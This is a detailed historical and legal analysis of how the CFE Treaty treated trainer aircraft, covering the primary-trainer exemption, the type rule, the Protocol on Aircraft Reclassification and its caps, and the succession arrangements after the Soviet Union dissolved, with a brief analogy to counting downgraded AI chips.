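# Trainer aircraft under the CFE Treaty: the primary trainer exemption, the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification, and what they offer for certifying downgraded AI chips

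## Why trainer aircraft were a problem for the CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, or CFE Treaty, is an arms control agreement that 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited the numbers of five kinds of heavy weapon in Europe: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The aim was to make it impossible to prepare a surprise attack or a large offensive across the continent. The signatories, which the treaty calls States Parties, were the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance: Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union. The limits applied in an "area of application", the parties' land territory from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, which Koulik and Kokoski (1991) put at over 6 million square kilometres in *Verification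 of the CFE Treaty*. American and Canadian soil lay outside the area, but American and Canadian forces stationed in Europe counted towards the limits.

The treaty entered into force in November 1992, after both the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact had ceased to exist, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. After consulting its NATO allies, Germany decided on 7 November 2023 to suspend the treaty, with legal effect from 8 April 2024, according to the German Federal Foreign Office. Other NATO members have also suspended it.

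Trainer aircraft were awkward for the CFE Treaty because air forces teach flying in stages. Beginners fly simple aircraft built for training, but pilots who move on to a fighter usually learn in a two-seat version of it, with an instructor in the second seat. That version may carry much of the original's weapons equipment, so a treaty that counts combat aircraft has to decide whether it is a trainer or a fighter. A treaty on AI accelerators, the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, would face a similar question if it left weaker chips uncounted, though this analogy does not come from the CFE documents.

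### The ceilings, and what counted against them

The treaty set two ceilings on combat aircraft. Article IV limited each group of States Parties to 6,800 in the area of application, and Article VI limited any single State Party to 5,150 (treaty text online at the Federation of American Scientists). The second figure came from the "sufficiency rule", which aimed to stop any one country from owning more than about a third of the equipment the treaty limited in the area, though for aircraft the share was nearer 38 percent. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) notes that only the Soviet Union had forces large enough to be constrained by the single-state ceilings.

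States had 40 months from entry into force to get under these limits, and flying surplus aircraft east of the Urals did not count as a reduction. A state could destroy an aircraft, put it on static display, or ground it for use in teaching mechanics. It could also reclassify an aircraft by disarming it and then keep flying it, but only if it was one of certain trainers. A state over its limit therefore had to give up or disarm each two-seater that counted as a combat aircraft, or give up a front-line fighter to keep it.

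The CFE Treaty requires states to report more kinds of equipment than it limits. Equipment "limited by the Treaty" means the five categories that count against a ceiling. Equipment "subject to the Treaty" includes those five and other equipment that states must report to one another although no ceiling on combat equipment applies to it. Primary trainers, which beginners fly, are only in the wider class because the definition of combat aircraft excludes them. Unarmed trainer aircraft, the treaty's term for reclassified two-seaters, are also only in the wider class. A state with 300 primary trainers would use none of its aircraft ceiling but would still have to report all 300 to the other 21 parties.

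This meant the negotiators could agree to stop counting an aircraft toward a ceiling while still keeping track of it. They did the same with helicopters. Attack helicopters fell under a ceiling, while combat support helicopters, which carry no guided weapons, only had to be reported and opened to inspection.

### Capability or mission

When the talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, NATO wanted to keep all aircraft out of the treaty, arguing that aircraft, unlike tanks, do not seize and hold ground. The Warsaw Pact wanted to include attack aircraft. After President George H. W. Bush changed the Western position in May 1989, both sides accepted limits on aircraft but disagreed about which aircraft to limit.

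The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, a chapter from the US On-Site Inspection Agency's history of its inspections under the treaty, describes how NATO and the Eastern side disagreed over which aircraft to count. NATO defined combat aircraft by capability and wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions. The Eastern side preferred to sort aircraft by mission. It argued that interceptors, which defend a country's own airspace, and combat aircraft used as trainers should not count, because they had no offensive mission and did not support ground forces.

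The Eastern argument had some merit. An interceptor regiment near Moscow does little for a tank offensive in Germany, and a two-seater used to teach landings does less. NATO had reasoned in much the same way when it tried to exclude all aircraft. But a government can change an aircraft's mission overnight. If a defence ministry moves a hundred uncounted two-seat fighters from a training base to a front-line unit, the country has a hundred more combat aircraft than it declared, even though the aircraft themselves are unchanged. NATO's negotiators feared that an exclusion by mission would create "a legal hiding place". The Soviet Union had already reassigned some 500 land-based aircraft from its ground-support forces to its navy and argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. The Western side replied that new insignia on the tail were poor evidence that a fighter would stay out of a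 land war.

Events after the signing suggest that the worry was reasonable. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the data exchanged in November 1990 showed that the Soviet High Command had also moved three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry, with 120 tanks, 753 armoured vehicles and 234 artillery pieces, and Soviet diplomats claimed that this equipment was now outside the treaty. Moscow did not agree until June 1991 to make further cuts equal to the ground weapons it had assigned to naval forces. The equipment included no aircraft, but reassigning it was the kind of relabelling that a mission test invites.

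Classifying aircraft by capability is also difficult, because almost any aircraft can be made to carry a bomb. NATO partly addressed this by offering to exempt basic trainers that a state could not easily equip for offensive operations. The proposed exemption was still based on capability, since it depended on how the aircraft could be modified rather than on its owner's stated purpose.

### The bargaining of 1989 and 1990

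The most detailed account of the numbers is in the chapters of the Senate committee's report that appear as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*. In July 1989 NATO proposed a ceiling of 5,700 for each side, covering all combat aircraft. The Warsaw Pact proposed 4,700, but the two figures were not directly comparable because the Pact's narrower definition left out defensive aircraft, trainers, land-based naval aircraft and strategic bombers.

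As a compromise, NATO then accepted 4,700 as the main figure and offered a separate ceiling of 500 for interceptors, along with the exemption for basic trainers. The Soviet Union wanted 1,500 interceptors plus 1,500 combat-capable trainers. In a working paper of 4 July 1990, it halved the trainer figure to 750 and agreed to count its medium-range Backfire bomber.

The issue remained unresolved through the summer. In early September, the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Fears Imperil Conventional Forces Pact* (1990) listed limits on the "numbers and kinds of aircraft" among the major open questions and reported that negotiators might postpone the whole subject to later talks. US Secretary of State James Baker hinted at the same thing in an interview that month.

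Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed the remaining issues in New York in late September and announced an agreement in principle on 3 October. They agreed to limit each country to 5,150 aircraft, which was the Soviet High Command's minimum requirement, according to the inspection agency's history. They left land-based naval aircraft to a separate political declaration, which allowed 430 per group and 400 per state outside the ceilings.

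The ceiling for each group of states had to accommodate a Soviet holding of 5,150 combat aircraft. A ceiling of 4,700 would have been too low for any single state to hold that many. Under NATO's original figure of 5,700, the Soviet Union would have had about 45 percent of all the combat aircraft that the treaty allowed in Europe, well above the 35 to 40 percent that Moscow had been asking for as a general rule. A ceiling of 6,800 lowered the share to 38 percent. The negotiators in Vienna approved the single-state limit first and agreed on 6,800 per group on 15 October. According to the Federation of American Scientists text of the Senate report, NATO accepted the higher ceiling in exchange for Moscow dropping its demand for separate sub-ceilings on interceptors and combat-capable trainers.

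Shevardnadze told reporters with a smile that "of course, the Soviet Union made all of the main concessions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Iron Out Details of European Arms Pact* (1990). He had a point about the definition, because interceptors and two-seat fighters would now count. The Soviet concession on numbers looks smaller. If the 4,700 limit still applied to everything else, the Soviet position of July 1990 adds up to 4,700 + 1,500 + 750, or 6,950 aircraft per group, and the final ceiling was 6,800. This sum is rough, because the Soviet Union had meanwhile agreed to count the Backfire, but it suggests that Moscow gave up its special allowance for trainers and got most of the room back in the general ceiling.

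The finished treaty includes a Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification, under which a state could remove up to 550 trainers from the count by disarming them, including no more than 130 MiG-25Us. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification* limits this right to seven named models, all Soviet designs. The origins of the scheme are poorly documented. Neither the Senate report nor the inspection agency's chapter on the treaty explains who proposed it, when it entered the talks, or how the parties arrived at 550. Baker and Shevardnadze refused to give details in October, and the newspapers of the time have nothing on it. Falkenrath's *Shaping Europe's Military Order* is the book-length history of the negotiations.

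The list contains only Soviet-designed aircraft, which suggests that NATO was making a concession to the Eastern side, which had asked for a trainer allowance all along. In return, NATO appears to have required that the aircraft lose their weapons equipment. If so, the Eastern side got an exemption for trainers, but each aircraft had to qualify under the capability test that it had opposed.

### What each side declared

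When the treaty was signed, every State Party declared its holdings in the area of application. The Federation of American Scientists lists the combat aircraft figures by country, and they show why trainers mattered much more to one side than to the other. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| | Declared, November 1990 | Ceiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 5,939 | 6,800 | 861 below |
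| Warsaw Pact | 8,372 | 6,800 | 1,572 above |
| Soviet Union alone | 6,445 | 5,150 | 1,295 above |

NATO was already under its ceiling, so it did not have to scrap any aircraft even under a strict definition. The Warsaw Pact had to cut 1,572, nearly a fifth of its holdings, and the Soviet Union accounted for most of that. The Soviet Union's five allies held 1,927 aircraft between them but could keep only 1,650 once the Soviet Union took its full 5,150. This helps explain why the East European governments had sided with NATO in September 1990 against a larger Soviet share.

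The Soviet Union had to cut a surplus of 1,295 aircraft. Using the full allowance of 550 trainers would have covered more than two fifths of that cut while keeping those aircraft in service as trainers.

The declared figures are open to some doubt. Based on earlier Soviet data, American officials had expected Moscow to declare about 3,000 more combat aircraft than it did. Soviet diplomats attributed the overall gap in their figures to large withdrawals of forces from Central and Eastern Europe, but a smaller discrepancy remained. James Woolsey, the US ambassador to the talks, told the Senate committee that the Soviet Union had not declared roughly 1,000 aircraft, though it had not tried to hide them. Many were apparently old and in storage at airfields. According to his testimony in the Federation of American Scientists text, Moscow raised its declared total by between 100 and 200 after discussions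 in the Joint Consultative Group, where all the parties settle questions about the treaty. About 800 aircraft remained undeclared. The Soviet side agreed that between 800 and 1,000 such aircraft had been in the treaty's area on the day of signature, but maintained that they were old and did not meet the treaty's definition.

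## Deciding whether a trainer counts as a combat aircraft

Moscow's claim that its old stored aircraft did not meet the definition rested on a few lines that are hard to apply on their own. To classify a trainer, a government had to read three provisions together. Article II defines combat aircraft and excludes primary trainers. The Protocol on Existing Types, an integral part of the treaty, lists the aircraft in each class. The type rule, a sentence beneath the list of combat aircraft, extends that list to every version of each aircraft on it. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), Britain's official edition of the full text, contains all three, with the lists as they stood at signature.

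### The definition in Article II

Article II(1)(K) first requires a combat aircraft to have either fixed wings or variable-geometry wings, which the pilot can sweep back in flight to go faster. The treaty defines helicopters separately.

The aircraft must also be "armed and equipped to engage targets". The weapons can be guided missiles, unguided rockets, bombs, guns, cannons or "other weapons of destruction". The last phrase covers weapons that fire no projectile, such as types not yet invented, according to the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (1991), which sent the treaty to the US Senate with an official commentary. The clause does not distinguish between air and ground targets, so it covers the interceptors that the Eastern side had wanted to leave out. It also sets no minimum weight or calibre, whereas a battle tank must weigh at least 16.5 tonnes and carry a gun of at least 75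 millimetres, and artillery must have a calibre of at least 100 millimetres. An aircraft with one gun and a sight could therefore meet the wording for a combat aircraft.

The definition then adds "any model or version of such an aircraft" that performs other military functions, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare. A fighter that carries cameras instead of guns therefore still counts. The words "such an aircraft" limit the clause to versions of armed aircraft, so a military transport plane with no combat version stays outside the definition. Training pilots is arguably another military function, in which case the clause would cover two-seat versions of fighters, armed or not. The type rule also covers these versions, so their status does not depend on that reading.

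The final sentence of the definition reads, "The term 'combat aircraft' does not include primary trainer aircraft." Without this exclusion, a beginner's jet with a gun pod and a few practice bombs would count as a combat aircraft, since it can engage a target. Article II defines 25 terms but does not define "primary trainer aircraft."

Article III separately exempts some combat aircraft from the count, including those still being manufactured, used only for research, kept as museum pieces, awaiting disposal or export, or crossing the area within seven days. It has no exemption for a combat aircraft that an air force uses only for teaching.

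### The sixteen primary trainers

The closest thing to a definition of a primary trainer is the heading of a list in Section II, paragraph 3 of the Protocol on Existing Types. The White House calls it a working definition. The aircraft must be "designed and constructed for primary flying training", and it may have only the "limited armament capability necessary for basic training in weapon delivery techniques". The list contains sixteen types, which the protocol does not sort by country.

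| Origin | Listed primary trainers |
|---|---|
| United States | T-2, T-33 (CT-133 in Canada), T-37, T-38 |
| Britain | Hawk, Jet Provost |
| France | Fouga |
| France and West Germany | Alpha Jet E |
| Italy | MB-326, PD-808 |
| Spain | C-101 Aviojet |
| Czechoslovakia | L-29, L-39 |
| Poland | I-22, TS-11 |
| Romania | IAR-99 |

All sixteen trainers on the list are jets. The list omits the propeller aircraft on which many pilots make their first flights, presumably because nobody expected them to take part in an air offensive. It also includes no Soviet designs. The Soviet air force taught beginners on Czechoslovak jets, and the two-seat versions of its own fighters counted as combat aircraft.

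The negotiators did not treat all trainers with attack versions alike. They listed the Alpha Jet A, the attack version that West Germany bought, as a combat aircraft, and the Alpha Jet E, the French training version, as a primary trainer. The Hawk and the L-39 can also carry weapons, but they appear only as primary trainers, with no version letter. The MB-339, an Italian two-seat jet trainer that can carry weapons too, appears only as a combat aircraft, again with no version letter.

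Hawks used to train students therefore did not count toward an air force's aircraft ceiling, but every MB-339 did. The treaty does not explain the difference. It probably mattered little to Italy, since NATO was well below its ceiling, but it suggests that the lists record what the negotiators agreed about each aircraft and not only what the definition implies. Italy also could not have removed its MB-339s from the count by disarming them, because the type is not among the seven that states could reclassify.

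### How the type rule works

The list of combat aircraft has about fifty types, from the F-84 of the early jet age to the MiG-31. Under the type rule, every model or version of a listed type is a combat aircraft of that type. The rule kept the lists short, since the negotiators could write "F-16" without listing its variants. It also prevented a state from escaping the count by giving a fighter a new version letter.

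The rule for armoured personnel carriers is looser. It also covers every version of a listed vehicle, except "look-alikes", which cannot carry an infantry squad and are named on a separate list. That list includes the command-post version of the Soviet BTR-40, but any other BTR-40 counts, even one with no room for soldiers. Combat aircraft have no such list, so a state that wanted to keep a two-seat fighter in service without counting it had to use the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification.

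The rule's coverage depends on what the negotiators chose to call a type. Northrop developed the T-38 trainer and the F-5 fighter from the same design, and a stricter treaty might have treated the T-38 as a version of the F-5. The lists name them separately, so a two-seat F-5 counts as a combat aircraft but a T-38 does not. Similarly, the combat list has "Alpha Jet A" rather than "Alpha Jet", so the rule covers only versions of the A.

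The type rule can bring an aircraft into the count, but the list of primary trainers has no matching rule that automatically keeps one out. A heavily armed new version of the Hawk would therefore not be exempt simply because it was a Hawk. On the most natural reading, it would still have to meet both conditions in the list's heading.

### Four aircraft, and an apparent contradiction

Four aircraft show how the provisions combine. The MiG-21U is the two-seat training version of the MiG-21, a Soviet fighter.

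| Aircraft | Can it use weapons? | Does it count? | How the owner can stop it counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-39 with light training armament | Yes | No | Nothing to do |
| Two-seat F-16 | Yes | Yes | Only by giving it up |
| MiG-21U with weapons fittings | Yes | Yes | Disarm and certify it |
| MiG-21U that never had weapons fittings | No | Yes | Certify it |

The L-39 can hit a target with a gun or a bomb, so it meets the definition of a combat aircraft in the opening words of Article II(1)(K). But the provision's last sentence excludes it, as long as its armament stays within what basic weapons training requires.

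The two-seat F-16 counts as a combat aircraft under both the definition and the type rule. It remains fully capable of combat despite the second seat. NATO governments considered such aircraft too valuable to disarm and did not try to have them added to the list of reclassifiable models.

A MiG-21U with weapons fittings counts as a combat aircraft for the same reasons as the F-16. However, the MiG-21U is one of the seven models that the Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification allows owners to disarm, certify as unarmed and stop counting.

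A MiG-21U that never had the fittings still counts as a combat aircraft under the type rule because it is a version of the MiG-21. Someone who read only the opening words of the definition would probably leave it out, since it is neither armed nor equipped to engage targets. The Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification confirms that it counts by providing specifically for such aircraft. The owner has nothing to disarm, but the aircraft counts until the owner certifies that it has none of the forbidden components.

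The rules count a MiG-21U toward the ceiling even if it cannot drop anything, while exempting an L-39 that can drop bombs. This makes more sense if the concern was what an air force could do with an aircraft after a few weeks of work than if the aim was to count the aircraft that could fight on a given day. A MiG-21U shares most of its design with a fighter, and an air force that flies both already has the weapons and the mechanics who know how to fit them. An L-39 would still be a slow trainer after a gun was added.

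The rule also made inspection easier. During a routine inspection, inspectors could examine equipment only as far as they needed to confirm by eye its number and its type, model or version. An inspector beside a runway can recognise a two-seat MiG-21 but cannot see whether wiring runs from the cockpit to the wing. If unarmed MiG-21s had been exempt from the start, inspectors could not have told which two-seaters to count without opening them up. Under the type rule they could count them all, and an owner who thought that some were harmless had to show it.

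The drawback is that the count includes some aircraft that pose no immediate threat. The Soviet Union was well over its ceiling, so it could not ignore this as a state with room to spare could.

### No ceiling, a yearly report and little inspection

The treaty put no numerical limit on primary trainers, so a state could build or buy as many as it liked. The negotiators did cap other equipment outside the five main categories when they saw a need. For example, an advancing army needs armoured bridge-laying vehicles to cross rivers, and the treaty limited how many of these could be in active units.

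States had to report their primary trainers even though the treaty did not limit them. Under the Protocol on Information Exchange, each state told the others which units held primary trainers, how many of each type they had, and the coordinates of their peacetime locations. The reports went down to the level of the wing or air regiment and covered units with primary trainers whether or not they also had combat aircraft. States exchanged this information at signature, 30 days after entry into force, and then every December, with figures valid for 1 January. They also had to report any change of 10 percent or more in a unit's holdings within five days, but only for treaty-limited equipment. States could therefore move primary trainers between units all year without notice, as long as the next annual report was correct.

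States also exchanged photographs and technical data. For a combat aircraft, they gave its type and national name. For a primary trainer, they also had to give the "type of armaments, if any". This was sensible because a trainer's exemption depended partly on what it could carry, whereas an F-16 counted regardless of its armament.

Inspection was much weaker for primary trainers, even though they belong to the equipment "subject to the Treaty". Under the detailed rules in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition, routine inspections covered "objects of verification", which are mostly units and sites that hold equipment limited by the treaty. A flying school with only primary trainers did not qualify. Inspectors also had the right to enter places that normally held certain kinds of equipment, to look for it in hardened shelters and to have the escorts declare it when it was covered. The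 list of such equipment includes combat aircraft and reclassified trainers, but not primary trainers.

Inspectors would have seen many primary trainers anyway, because an inspection gave general access to a site. They could photograph any equipment subject to the treaty, including a primary trainer parked near the fighters. The gap mattered more at bases that had no fighters. Another state could ask for a challenge inspection, in which a team searches an area of its choice of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse, but then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no equipment limited by the treaty, and that assurance did not have to cover primary trainers.

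### Adding a new aircraft to the lists

The lists describe the aircraft of November 1990, so the treaty includes a procedure for updating them as air forces replace their aircraft. When a new type, or a new version of a listed type, entered service in the area of application, its owner had to notify all the other parties and send them photographs and technical data. Within 60 days of the notification, the parties had to begin updating the lists in the Joint Consultative Group. Under Article II, such updates are not amendments to the treaty, so the 22 governments did not have to ratify an amendment for each new trainer.

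The 60-day deadline applies only to starting, and nothing sets a date for finishing. The group decides by consensus, which the White House explains as the absence of any objection, so one state could hold up an entry indefinitely. Its proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise, so an outsider might never learn why an aircraft is on one list rather than the other.

A delay would matter less for a new fighter than for a new trainer. The ceilings apply to combat aircraft "as defined in Article II", and the White House confirms that they cover aircraft developed in the future. A new fighter would therefore count from the day it entered service in the area, whether or not the group had listed it. But the owner of a new armed trainer would call it a primary trainer, and the parties would have only the two conditions in the heading to judge it by. The treaty has no default rule for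 counting the aircraft while they disagree.

The duty to notify began when an aircraft entered service inside the area of application, so the United States did not have to notify anyone of an aircraft it flew only at home.

### How well the exclusion holds

A primary trainer has to satisfy both conditions. A fighter with all its weapons equipment removed fails the first because it was not built for primary training, so it has to go through reclassification. A purpose-built trainer with a full set of guided weapons fails the second.

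"Designed and constructed for" refers to the purpose of the people who built the aircraft. That purpose is fixed once the aircraft exists, unlike the owner's current use, on which the Eastern side's mission test relied. The condition therefore stops a state from relabelling its existing fighters as trainers.

The condition on original design is less effective for aircraft that do not exist yet. A state that wanted an uncounted light attack aircraft could order one and describe it as a trainer from the start, and manufacturers do sell the same airframe for both jobs. The word "primary" is little help, since the treaty does not define it and the list includes the T-38, a supersonic jet that few would consider suitable for beginners. The condition also does not restrict later use. L-39s would still meet it if an air force formed a ground-attack squadron out of them.

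The armament limit is meant to prevent attack aircraft from being passed off as trainers. It covers what the aircraft can carry, so an owner could not meet it by removing the bombs before an inspection. The phrase "necessary for basic training" gives some idea of how much armament is allowed. A student can learn to aim with a gun and small practice bombs, and it would be hard to argue that the student also needs a long-range guided missile.

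But the treaty puts no figure on "limited". It could have set a maximum weight of weapons or number of attachment points, as it set weights and calibres for tanks and guns. A rack that holds a practice bomb may also hold a live one of the same size. Upgrades are also a problem. If a state wires its Hawks to fire air-to-air missiles, it has to notify the others if the result is a new version, but the state itself decides that in the first instance. Photographs might not help, because the protocol requires new ones only where a version differs significantly on the outside. Inspectors had a right to look inside trainers certified as unarmed, but not inside primary trainers. Unless another government learned of the wiring by its own means, the main evidence would be the owner's entry under "type of armaments".

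The wording is therefore looser than the type rule, and no ceiling limits how much a state could gain by stretching it. The negotiators seem to have accepted this because most of the sixteen are slow and carry little, so an air force that cheated by arming them would have spent its money on poor attack aircraft. That protection depends on trainers staying much weaker than fighters, and nothing in the treaty keeps them that way except the undefined word "limited".

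## Choosing reclassification and staying within its caps

The Soviet Union was 1,295 combat aircraft over its limit when it signed the treaty, so it had to decide what to do with its two-seat fighters as well as its other combat aircraft. Article VIII allowed four methods: destruction, static display, ground instruction and, for the seven listed trainers, reclassification. Only reclassification left the owner with an aircraft its pilots could keep flying.

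### What each method cost the owner

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* contains the rules for everything except reclassification. To destroy a combat aircraft, a state could cut the fuselage into three parts, severing the nose just in front of the cockpit and the tail near the middle of the wing. The cuts could not follow the assembly joints, where mechanics might have put the pieces back together. The state could instead crush the fuselage to reduce its height, width or length by at least 30 percent.

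When a state destroyed an aircraft, only the fuselage had to go to the reduction site, so the air force could keep the wings and engines as spares. Several governments had insisted on keeping the wings, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*, the official US commentary on the reduction rules. The fuselage had to arrive as a single assembled piece, which prevented a state from gathering scrap from derelict aircraft and claiming credit for destroying a real one.

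A state could also shoot down up to 200 of its aircraft as target drones. The negotiators capped this method because they could not agree on a right to inspect the shooting. Instead, the state had to send the other parties documentary evidence within 90 days. A state could also claim credit for some aircraft lost in accidents, even without photographs, since many military aircraft crash at sea.

An aircraft for static display had to have fuel tanks that could no longer hold fuel. Its owner also had to remove the engine and damage the mounts, or fill the engine compartment with concrete or resin. For ground instruction, the owner had three options:

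- cut the fuselage in two;
- remove the engines, wreck their mounts, and remove the fuel tanks or fill them with concrete or resin;
- remove the weapons equipment and the tail fin, wreck the fin's mounts, and fill all but one of the fuel tanks.

The third option could leave student mechanics with an engine they could run, but not with an aircraft that anyone could fly.

The caps on display, instruction and accidents were percentages of each state's "maximum level" of combat aircraft, the share of its group's ceiling that it had notified at signature. The last column of the table applies these percentages to the Soviet level of 5,150, rounding down.

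| Method | What the owner had afterwards | Cap per state | Soviet Union's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting up or crushing | Spare parts | None | No limit |
| Target drone | Wreckage | 200 | 200 |
| Accident | Wreckage | 1.5% | 77 |
| Static display | An exhibit | 1%, or 8 if greater | 51 |
| Ground instruction | A teaching aid | 5% | 257 |
| Reclassification | A flying trainer | 550 | 550 |

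The four capped methods other than reclassification add up to 585 aircraft. If the Soviet Union had used all four in full, it would still have had to cut up or crush 710 aircraft to remove its declared surplus. Reclassifying 550 trainers as well would have reduced that number to 160. The 585 includes 77 aircraft lost in accidents, which no air force would plan to have, so both numbers would have been higher in practice, but the difference between them would still have been 550.

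Reclassification also had a drawback. The owner had to remove the equipment for using weapons, so instructors could no longer teach gunnery or bombing in the aircraft. The air force would have to teach those skills in primary trainers, which had limited armament, or in two-seaters that still counted toward the ceiling. In return, each certified trainer freed a place under the ceiling for a fighter.

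Reclassification was lenient compared with the treaty's other reductions. The Protocol on Reduction generally requires states to reduce equipment in a way that prevents its restoration or further military use. Tanks converted into bulldozers or fire engines could not serve with a state's conventional armed forces, but a reclassified MiG could stay with the same air force and train pilots for the same fighters. This leniency helps explain why the negotiators limited both which models qualified and how many aircraft a state could reclassify.

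### Seven models and no others

The Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification lists the seven eligible trainers by designation only.

| Model in the text | Aircraft it was based on |
|---|---|
| SU-15U | Su-15, an interceptor for defending Soviet airspace |
| SU-17U | Su-17, a fighter-bomber with variable-geometry wings |
| MiG-15U | MiG-15, a jet fighter of the late 1940s |
| MiG-21U | MiG-21, a light supersonic fighter |
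| MiG-23U | MiG-23, a fighter with variable-geometry wings |
| MiG-25U | MiG-25, a very fast interceptor and reconnaissance aircraft |
| UIL-28 | Il-28, a twin-engined jet bomber dating from the late 1940s |

The treaty never defines "combat-capable trainer aircraft". The negotiators agreed in general terms that a two-cockpit version of a single-cockpit aircraft could be a candidate for this list, and then bargained over which candidates to include. The two-seat F-16 would also have qualified as a candidate, but it is not on the list.

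NATO chose not to put its own two-seaters forward for reclassification. They were generally versions of modern types, whereas the listed Soviet models were versions of older aircraft, had limited combat value and served mainly for training. The owner of a Soviet model therefore lost much less by disarming it. NATO was also already below its ceiling, so it had little need to reclassify aircraft.

The same reasoning seems to have applied within the Soviet fleet. The list omits the two-seat versions of the MiG-29 and Su-27, the newest Soviet fighters in 1990. It also omits the two-seat Su-22, the export model of the Su-17, which Poland and Czechoslovakia flew. On a literal reading, their Su-22 trainers had to stay in the count, although they differed little from an aircraft the Soviet Union could reclassify.

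Every State Party had the right to reclassify, not just members of the Eastern group. Germany took over East Germany's Soviet-built aircraft at unification in October 1990, so a NATO member may have had some of the seven models too.

The protocol describes the list as "final and not subject to revision". The Joint Consultative Group could change other parts of the treaty. It could update the lists of existing types, add vehicles to the list of tanks and armoured vehicles that states could convert for civilian use, and approve new methods of destruction. States with large surpluses had asked for the power to approve new methods because they feared that the agreed ones might prove burdensome. The group could not add trainers to the protocol's list, so a state that wanted an eighth model would have needed an amendment to the treaty.

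Closing the list made sense because the negotiators had drawn it up without a definition. The group would have had no agreed standard for judging a new candidate and would have had to bargain over every addition. The closed list also limited the procedure to a fleet that was already ageing. But it left no way to correct an omission such as the Su-22 or add a later two-seater with little combat value.

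### The caps of 550 and 130

A state could remove no more than 550 aircraft from the count through reclassification, and no more than 130 of them could be MiG-25Us. Both caps included aircraft that the owner disarmed and aircraft that never had weapons fittings and needed only certification, so a MiG-21U that never had the fittings used up as much of the 550 as one that had to be disarmed.

Suppose that a state has 150 MiG-25Us and 450 other listed trainers, 600 in all. It may remove 550, so 50 stay in the count. It can choose which ones, within limits:

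- If it removes as many MiG-25Us as it can, it takes out 130 of them and 420 of the others. That leaves 20 MiG-25Us and 30 others in the count.
- If it prefers to remove all 450 of the others, it has room for only 100 MiG-25Us. The 50 aircraft left in the count are then all MiG-25Us.

Whatever it chooses, at least 20 of the 50 will be MiG-25Us. In general, a state with M MiG-25Us and N other listed trainers can remove the smaller of two numbers: 550, or N plus the smaller of M and 130. In the example, the second number is 450 + 130 = 580, so the overall cap of 550 applies.

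The cap of 130 on MiG-25Us can also limit how many aircraft a state removes from the count. A state with 200 MiG-25Us and 300 other listed trainers is under the overall cap of 550, but it can remove only 300 + 130 = 430 aircraft. The other 70 MiG-25Us stay in the count, even though the state has 120 places left under the overall cap.

A state with more eligible trainers than it could reclassify would have good reason to start with those that had never had weapons fittings, since it would have nothing to remove from them. It would probably leave in the count the aircraft it most wanted for weapons training. It could still destroy the rest or use them for ground instruction, up to the cap on ground instruction.

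The protocol gives no reason for the lower cap, and the origin of the 130 figure is as unclear as that of the 550. The aircraft's performance is one plausible explanation. The MiG-25 could fly at nearly three times the speed of sound, and the Soviet air force used some versions for reconnaissance. A disarmed two-seater would keep much of the MiG-25's speed and altitude, which might have made NATO more worried about cameras being put back in. But the figure may just reflect how many MiG-25Us the Soviet Union wanted to keep as trainers.

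In practice the overall cap was aimed at the Soviet Union, the only Warsaw Pact member with an air force large enough for it to matter. The cap was 550 aircraft for each state, so the six members were in theory allowed 3,300 between them. But the five smaller members declared only 1,927 combat aircraft of all kinds, and none of them is likely to have had anywhere near 550 two-seaters.

The cap of 550 was substantial for the Soviet Union, equal to about 8 percent of a group's ceiling of 6,800 and about 35 percent of the 1,572 aircraft by which the Warsaw Pact exceeded that ceiling. The cap also limited what NATO stood to lose if the arrangement failed. If the Soviet Union had reclassified 550 trainers, kept a full 5,150 counted aircraft and then secretly rearmed every trainer, it would have had 5,700 combat aircraft, about 11 percent more than its limit. The additional aircraft would have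 been two-seat versions of older types. That would have been a serious violation, but NATO could calculate this worst case in advance, which it could not do for primary trainers because they had no cap.

### Eight heirs to one Soviet allowance

On 15 May 1992, eight Soviet successor states with territory in the area of application signed the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992) in Tashkent. They divided the Soviet level of 5,150 combat aircraft among themselves. Russia received 3,450, Ukraine 1,090, Belarus 260, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia 100 each, and Moldova 50. Kazakhstan, which has only a small territory in the area, received none.

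The Tashkent agreement did not divide the right to reclassify trainers. As a general rule, each of the eight would fully exercise the treaty's rights and meet its obligations, and Russia would take responsibility for former Soviet forces still in Germany, Poland and the Baltic states. All the treaty's parties then met in Oslo, where the *Final Document of the Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties* (1992), signed on 5 June, recognised the eight as States Parties and adapted the parts of the treaty that referred to the Soviet Union, but did not change the trainer caps.

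The caps apply to "each State Party", so on a literal reading each of the eight Soviet successor states acquired its own right to remove up to 550 trainers from the count, including 130 MiG-25Us. The Soviet allowance of 550 would have become a combined 4,400. Even Kazakhstan, which could not have kept any counted combat aircraft in the area, could have kept reclassified trainers there.

A Soviet helicopter exemption seems at first to strengthen this reading. The treaty let the Soviet Union exclude up to 100 Mi-24 helicopters of two special versions from the count. In Tashkent the successor states divided the 100 among themselves, including 50 for Russia, 18 for Ukraine and 16 for Belarus. In the Oslo document, governments then rewrote the clause to make the 100 a combined total for all eight successors. They could have treated the 550 trainers the same way but did not.

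But the helicopter clause made an exception for the Soviet Union by name, so it needed new wording once that country was gone, while the trainer clause mentioned no country and still made sense. The governments may have left the trainer clause unchanged without considering that they were multiplying the allowance by eight. A government that wanted one shared cap could have argued that NATO had accepted 550 aircraft from a single Soviet air force, and that the Oslo document was not meant to change anyone's rights or obligations.

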